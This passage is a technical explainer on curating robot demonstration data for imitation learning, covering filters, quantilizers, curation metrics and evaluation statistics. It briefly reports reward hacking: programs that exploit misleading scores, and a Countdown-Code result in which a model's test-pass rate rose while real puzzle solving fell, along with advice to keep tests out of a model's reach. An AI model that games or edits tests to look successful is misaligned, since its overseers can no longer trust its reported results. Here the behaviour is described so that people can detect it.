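Carey adds that the guarantee holds only if the proxy overestimates performance, or at least does not underestimate it by much. Suppose some attempts score poorly on speed because the operator was keeping a full cup level. The log may be acceptable on average only because of these careful attempts, and a filter for speed would remove them while keeping the spills. If the benefits the proxy misses have no upper limit, only plain imitation of the whole log has a guarantee.

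Finally, the mathematics covers only actions that the demonstrators took. A network that generalises can take other actions, and Carey proves that there is no lower limit on the true performance of a strategy that does so.

### Human play filtered by a misleading score

Carey also tested quantilizers on recordings of people, by giving three games a misleading score and cloning the top-scoring attempts:

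| Game | Recorded attempts | Misleading score | What the designers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | To reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | To stay up and travel far |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points | Points without trapping the ball |

The pinball recordings came from a public collection of people playing Atari games. In the pinball game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there.

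Programs trained to maximise the misleading score exploited it in all three games. The hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball program trapped the ball. Clones of high-scoring human play did better by the true measure. For a log of human play, the more important comparison is with cloning all of it, and those results were mixed. Keeping the top 1% of Hopper attempts gave a substantial gain over cloning all of them, while milder filters made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, filtering did somewhat worse than no filtering. The abstract's claim that quantilization beats the baselines is more favourable than the paper's results.

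Hopper shows why a bad score can still be a useful filter. Among people trying to hop forward, those who lean further also tend to travel further. This correlation fails only for behaviour that nobody in the log showed, such as falling over on purpose. A proxy is usually most reliable within the range of what people do, which favours choosing among their attempts over searching freely for the highest score.

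Of the three games, the theory offers a guarantee only for Video Pinball, because the trick there can only lower the true score. Yet the filter brought no clear benefit in that game, probably because the network had few attempts to learn from and only approximates the behaviour it imitates. These tests used filtering, so they don't show how a return-conditioned policy would behave on the same recordings.

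### Asking for more than any demonstrator did

A return-conditioned policy often performs badly when its target return is higher than any in the data. If it does score higher than every recording, it must do something that no single recording contains.

Suppose people record themselves updating a customer database. Half save a backup but skip previewing their changes, and the other half preview their changes but skip the backup. Each shortcut saves a minute and is fairly safe because the other precaution remains. If the user asks a model trained on these recordings to finish a minute faster than anyone did, the obvious way is to skip both. The recordings contain no examples of the harm this can cause, because nobody skipped both.

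A policy can skip both precautions even without an extreme target. If the screen doesn't show whether a backup exists and the policy has no memory of earlier steps, a plain clone skips each precaution independently half the time, so it skips both in 25% of its attempts. Memory would help guard against this, because a policy that sees its earlier steps would not mix the two habits.

### Unshown and unwanted behaviour

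None of this means that a robot should do only what people showed it. Amin and colleagues explicitly want robots that are faster and more reliable than the people who steer them. Carey notes that designers sometimes value an unexpected solution, and can use one to find and fix errors in the reward. Whether a behaviour appears in the log and whether anyone wants it are separate matters:

| | Wanted | Unwanted |
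|---|---|---|
| In the log | Gripping the cup firmly | Throwing the cup |
| Not in the log | Moving both arms at once | Skipping both the backup and the preview |

Comparing the robot's behaviour with the nearest recording can only show which row it belongs to. Restricting the robot to recorded behaviour would have allowed the throw but prevented it from using both arms.

Whether people would accept a behaviour depends partly on why demonstrators rarely or never showed it. An operator with a single controller can't move both arms at once, so the absence of two-armed movement from the log isn't evidence of what people want. Any operator could have thrown a cup at any time, but 99% of attempts didn't include a throw, although throwing was faster. When people consistently pass up an easy way to get a better score, they probably know of a drawback that the score doesn't measure. They may also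 not have thought of the behaviour, so the designer should show them a video of the robot, without its score, and ask whether they would accept the result.

A measurement that played no part in training is stronger evidence. In Countdown-Code, the rate of passing the test rose while the rate of solving the original puzzle fell sharply, and the gap between them revealed the cheating. The designer could inspect the cups for cracks, weigh the remaining tea or record the force on the shelf. A robot that has found a better technique should do well on these measures too.

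The designer can also close the suspected loophole and run the robot again. For example, a low board above the front of the shelf stops throws but not placements. For programming tasks, Khalifa and colleagues similarly recommend putting the tests where the model can't edit them. A drop in success after such a change suggests that the robot depended on the loophole, but it may also mean that the robot copes badly with anything unfamiliar. On HumanEval, a program can likewise fail the hidden tests because of an ordinary bug, so Khalifa and colleagues had another model check each program for copied answers. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

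These measurements can also help set the filter's threshold. If every throw cracks the cup, the cup stays intact in 98.3% of the successful attempts in the throwing log, 90% of the fastest 100 and none of the fastest 10. A designer who gradually tightens the filter should stop when the second measure, such as the share of intact cups, starts to fall, even if the score is still rising.

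## Checking what was discarded and the policy that results

Every method described so far can misjudge which recorded actions were mistakes. A designer can check for such errors in five ways, listed roughly from least to most effort: marking mistakes by hand, seeing which demonstrators' data the filter dropped, training comparison policies, measuring how much the policy changed, and running the robot. The examples below use filters, but the same checks work for weights and quality labels if actions with a low weight or a "bad" label count as discarded.

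### Marking mistakes by hand

Someone marks the mistakes in a sample of recordings without seeing what the filter decided. Recall is the share of mistakes that the filter discards, and precision is the share of discarded attempts that contain a mistake. In the original cup log, keeping only the successes discards 150 of the 300 edge grips and also 70 firm ones:

recall = 150 / 300 = 50%

precision = 150 / 220 = 68%

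Discarding attempts at random would have a precision of 30%, so the success label does help, but half of the mistakes remain.

If a filter discards only 5% of a log, a random sample of 100 attempts contains about five discards, too few to judge the filter. Sampling discarded and kept attempts separately, then scaling up the counts, works better. In the cup log, 50 discarded attempts should contain about 34 edge grips and 50 kept ones about 10. Scaled up to all 220 discarded and 780 kept attempts, this gives about 150 and 156 edge grips, so the filter's recall, the share of edge grips it discards, is about 49%.

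When a filter removes segments, the result also depends on where the annotator marks the start and end of each mistake. Wang and colleagues checked this for ALIGN by moving the marked boundaries by up to 10 frames. On the key-hanging task, ALIGN scored 89.9 and the RECAP-style labels scored 88.5 on a measure that combines precision and recall. ALIGN no longer led when they widened every bad segment by 10 frames on each side.

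A filter can look better than it is when faulty recordings differ in length from good ones. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven automatic quality metrics on simulated recordings of a robot arm moving a bowl to a plate. In the faulty recordings, the gripper opened during the lift and dropped the bowl. These ran to the time limit of 500 steps, while the good ones ended after about 325. Bedi measured detection as the chance that a random good recording scores higher than a random faulty one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Four of the seven metrics reached 1, but so did length alone. After Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the same four ranged from 0.44 to 0.76.

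### Who and what the filter dropped

Some discarded actions are harder to replace than others, so the designer should compare the share kept for each operator, starting position and kind of event. In the earlier log of front and back starts, a success filter keeps 96% of attempts from the front and 60% from the back. The designer should also check combinations of these categories, because if one operator recorded most of the back starts, dropping that person's work also removes most of those starts.

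A filter based on time will mostly drop recordings from slow operators. This can hurt the policy, since the slowest operators' recordings in robomimic improved the policy with memory.

Annotators should mark recoveries separately from mistakes, because a filter's precision and recall on mistakes don't show whether it also removed the recoveries. In the recording where the operator knocks the cup over in steps 31–40 and sets it upright in steps 41–60, a filter that cuts steps 31–60 has 100% recall and 33% precision, counted by steps, but it removes the entire recovery. If a starting position or a type of recovery has nearly disappeared after filtering, the designer can restore some of the discarded data or record more before training.

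### Training the controls

Comparing the filtered policy with one trained on the whole log shows whether filtering helped. A second control discards the same number of attempts at random, which shows the effect of having less data. For the cup log, this control would train on 780 attempts, 30% of them with edge grips, compared with 19.2% after success filtering. Training at several thresholds shows whether the result depends on one lucky choice. Each version needs the same number of training steps and several training runs.

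In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) trained every policy on exactly 150 simulated demonstrations so that differences in quantity could not affect the comparison. In each log, 40% of the demonstrations were faulty. When the faults were mild, such as tremor, the best filter raised success from 55.3% to 71.3%, almost matching the 72.0% achieved with clean data. When the gripper released the object too early, the best filter raised success only from 36.0% to 48.0%, compared with 62.7% for clean data. A filter that favoured smooth movement gave 27.3%, lower than with no filter, though with three training runs the drop could be chance.

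Bedi attributes the difference to how cloning averages its data. Tremor pushes the arm in all directions, so its effects largely cancel out. An early release is the same wrong action in the same part of the task, so more recordings of it reinforce the mistake.

### Why a good detector can be a poor filter

In the bowl test, the log had 16 good recordings and 64 faulty ones, and each filter kept the 60 with the highest scores. The table shows four of the seven scores, with detection measured after the cut to equal length:

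| Recordings that score highest | Detection | Robot's success |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper opens late | 0.80 | 13.3% |
| Close to known good recordings | 0.71 | 58.9% |
| Movement resembles the average good recording | 0.64 | 90.0% |
| Actions vary little | 0.28 | 77.8% |
| No filter | – | 3.3% |
| Only the 16 good recordings | – | 93.3% |

Across all seven scores, how well a score detected faults was almost unrelated to the success of the policy trained on the data it filtered. The score that detected faults best produced the second-worst of these policies, and one that detected them worse than guessing produced a fairly good one.

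According to Bedi, a filter can remove good recordings that the policy needs, and the detection measure covers the whole ranking, while a filter cuts it at only one point. The gripper score ranked faulty recordings by how late the gripper opened, so it kept the late ones and dropped some good recordings. The resemblance score was less accurate overall but removed the recordings that differed most from good ones.

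The size of the cut also matters. Each filter kept 60 recordings, but only 16 good ones were available, so at least 44 of the 60 (73%) were faulty. Even a perfect detector would have discarded only 20 of the 64 faulty recordings, a recall of 31%. Since every training set was still mostly faulty, the large differences in success probably depend on which faulty recordings remained.

The test covers one fault in one task, with only three training runs per filter. For one score, the standard deviation between runs was 42 points. The resemblance score also requires known good recordings for comparison, which a designer may not have. A similar score in the earlier study compared each recording with the average of the whole log, faults included. The policy trained with that filter succeeded 37.3% of the time, barely better than with no filter.

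*CUPID* ranks demonstrations by their estimated effect on the policy's return, so it does not rely on detecting faults in them. Estimating this effect requires trial runs of the policy.

### Choosing a score for each phase

The gripper fault occurs only during the lift, so a designer might score each phase of the task separately, using whichever score works best there, and average the results. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, tested this on three simulated tasks with the same mix of 16 good and 64 faulty recordings. Each figure is the average success rate over five training runs:

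| Data kept | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 10.7% | 64.0% | 13.3% |
| Filtered by one score for the whole recording | 92.0% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
| Filtered by one score, applied in each phase | 91.3% | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| Filtered by a different score for each phase | 86.0% | 78.0% | 22.7% |
| Only the good recordings | 93.3% | 90.7% | 97.3% |

Choosing a score for each phase was never the best filter, and on two tasks it was the worst. Bedi attributes this to dilution, since the lift contains all the evidence of the fault but counts for only a quarter of the average. Suppose a faulty recording ranks at the 10th percentile for its lift and at the 60th for each of the other three phases, for an average of 47.5. A good recording at the 90th percentile for its lift and the 30th for each of the others averages 45, so the filter ranks the faulty one higher.

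The evidence shows no benefit from filtering phase by phase, but does not firmly establish harm. On Task 2, the phase-by-phase filter gave 0% success in one training run and 90% to 100% in the other four. The paper concludes that the best score for a phase does not carry over between tasks, yet for each phase, its results show the same score performing best on two of the three tasks. Because the method still keeps or drops whole recordings, the result is not evidence against deleting only the faulty segment, as GiB does.

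On Task 2, the no-filter control did slightly better than filtering with one score per recording. Without that control, the filter's 58.0% might have looked like an improvement.

### Measuring how far the policy moved

As described earlier, the difference between a clone of the successful attempts, π₊, and a clone of the whole log, μ, shows how much filtering should help. Russo estimates this change from N successful attempts that neither clone trained on:

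change = (1/N) × Σ_attempts Σ_steps χ²(π₊‖μ)

The result, 0.055 in the cup log, equals the expected relative improvement if we ignore the effect of reaching different states. The calculation needs no new trials or outcome labels.

It needs both policies' probabilities for every possible action. Averaging the squared relative change over only the recorded actions would give 0.044 in the cup log, because successful attempts already contain more firm grips. Diffusion and flow-matching policies don't normally output these probabilities, so a designer can instead give both policies the same images and random starting numbers and compare their actions, but the result doesn't equal the improvement.

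Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts also differ a little. The distance between two clones of the whole log trained this way shows how much change to ignore.

A change near zero means filtering will help little, even if the log contains many mistakes. More trials would not fix that, but labels for individual steps or new demonstrations might.

A large change does not prove that the policy improved. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, selecting only returns of 1 gives a change of 1, about 18 times the change in the cup log. The chance of a return of 1 doubles, as the measure predicts, but the average return falls. A network trained on too few successes can also change a lot without improving. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in realistic training.

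### What 30 trials can settle

In the bowl-stacking tests by Wang and colleagues, ALIGN's full method succeeded in 27 of 30 runs and the version with text labels in 21. The 95% intervals for the true success rates are about 74% to 97% and 52% to 83%. If the two sets of runs were independent, the interval for the difference would be about −1 to +39 percentage points.

Testing both policies from the same starting positions can make a difference between them easier to detect, if the designer records which runs each one succeeded in. Suppose the better policy succeeded in every run where the other did, plus six more. McNemar's test, which uses only the runs where the two policies' outcomes differ, gives a p-value of 0.03. If the better policy instead succeeded in nine runs where the other failed, and failed in three where the other succeeded, the totals would be the same but the p-value would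 be 0.15.

Smaller differences need far more runs. According to *Physical AI* (2026), an 80% chance of distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% at the 5% significance level requires about 356 independent trials per policy. By the same standard, detecting the gain from filtering the cup log would require about 1,340, nearly twice the earlier figure for reaching two standard errors. Published success rates are hard to judge this way because many papers omit the number of trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands reported it.

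Stopping as soon as an ordinary test looks significant produces too many false positives. Sequential tests, such as the one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), let a designer stop early when the difference is clear, and *Physical AI* reports using up to 32% fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded scores, which give more information per run than a success-or-failure result.

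### Why the lowest validation loss misleads

Validation loss, the cloning loss on recordings kept out of training, takes very little compute, but using it to choose between versions of a policy led to poor choices in the tests by Mandlekar and colleagues. When the log contains mistakes, one reason is that a policy can lower its loss by predicting them. In the cup example, a policy that always grips firmly has an infinite loss because it assigns zero probability to the recorded edge grips. Removing the failures from the validation data does not help, since 150 edge grips remain among the successes.

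*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared such measures with the results of 930 runs in which a low-cost arm had to drop a green ball into a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations. For each kind, more demonstrations lowered the error in predicting held-out actions and raised the success rate. Among policies of the same kind trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not usefully predict which would succeed more often.

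Held-out error could be badly misleading when comparing different kinds of policy. Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its resting position. This failure doesn't show up on held-out demonstrations, because the person always moved. When Cowling trimmed the idle frames before the person's first movement, success rose from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70, although the error was slightly worse. An outcome label would probably not flag those frames.

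For diffusion and flow-matching policies, the loss measures how well the network removes noise added to an action, not how good its final action is. During training, the held-out loss rose two- to fivefold while the error in the final actions fell by up to 29%.

Offline measures are still useful for narrower purposes. For SmolVLA, one of the four policies, lower action error went with higher success among runs in which the arm moved (a correlation of −0.81). Cowling also cites earlier work in which error predicted success better when measured only on the critical parts of a task. With hand-marked recordings, a designer can check whether a policy still favours the marked mistakes and, if it does, reject it before running any trials.

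The final choice of policy still requires trials, but the best score in those trials tends to overstate the chosen policy's true success rate. If ten policies all have a true success rate of 70% and each gets 30 runs, the best will score about 82% on average. Picking the best of ten filter thresholds inflates the score in the same way, so the chosen policy needs a fresh set of runs. Each threshold also needs several trained networks, because networks trained on the same data can perform very differently. In Cowling's study, four SmolVLA networks trained on the same 200 demonstrations started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs.

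### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses many marked mistakes | Operators recovered, or the mistake did no harm that time | Label individual steps |
| The filter discards many correct actions | Unrelated failures, or one mistake condemns a whole recording | Remove only the faulty segment, or keep the data with quality labels |
| One starting position or operator almost disappears | The score measures difficulty or speed | Rank attempts within each starting position, or record more |
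| The filtered policy does no better than one trained after a random discard | The label does not identify harmful mistakes | Inspect the discards and change the label or threshold |
| The filter detects faults well, but the policy is poor | The most harmful faults remain, or needed examples are gone | Compare several filters by the policies they produce |
| The policy barely changes | Every attempt succeeded, everyone made the same mistake, or the network ignores the label | Collect different demonstrations or label steps, and test the effect of the label |
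| The policy changes a lot, but success falls | Lucky attempts, a poor proxy label or too little data | Lower the threshold and check how other attempts with the same actions ended |
| The score rises while a separate measure falls | A shortcut that the label rewards | Close the loophole and correct the label |
| The robot never starts moving | Idle frames at the start of recordings | Trim them and count failed starts separately |
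| The robot fails after its first slip | The filter removed the recoveries | Restore them or record new ones |
| Results differ widely between training runs | Too little data or unstable training | Train several networks per condition and add data |
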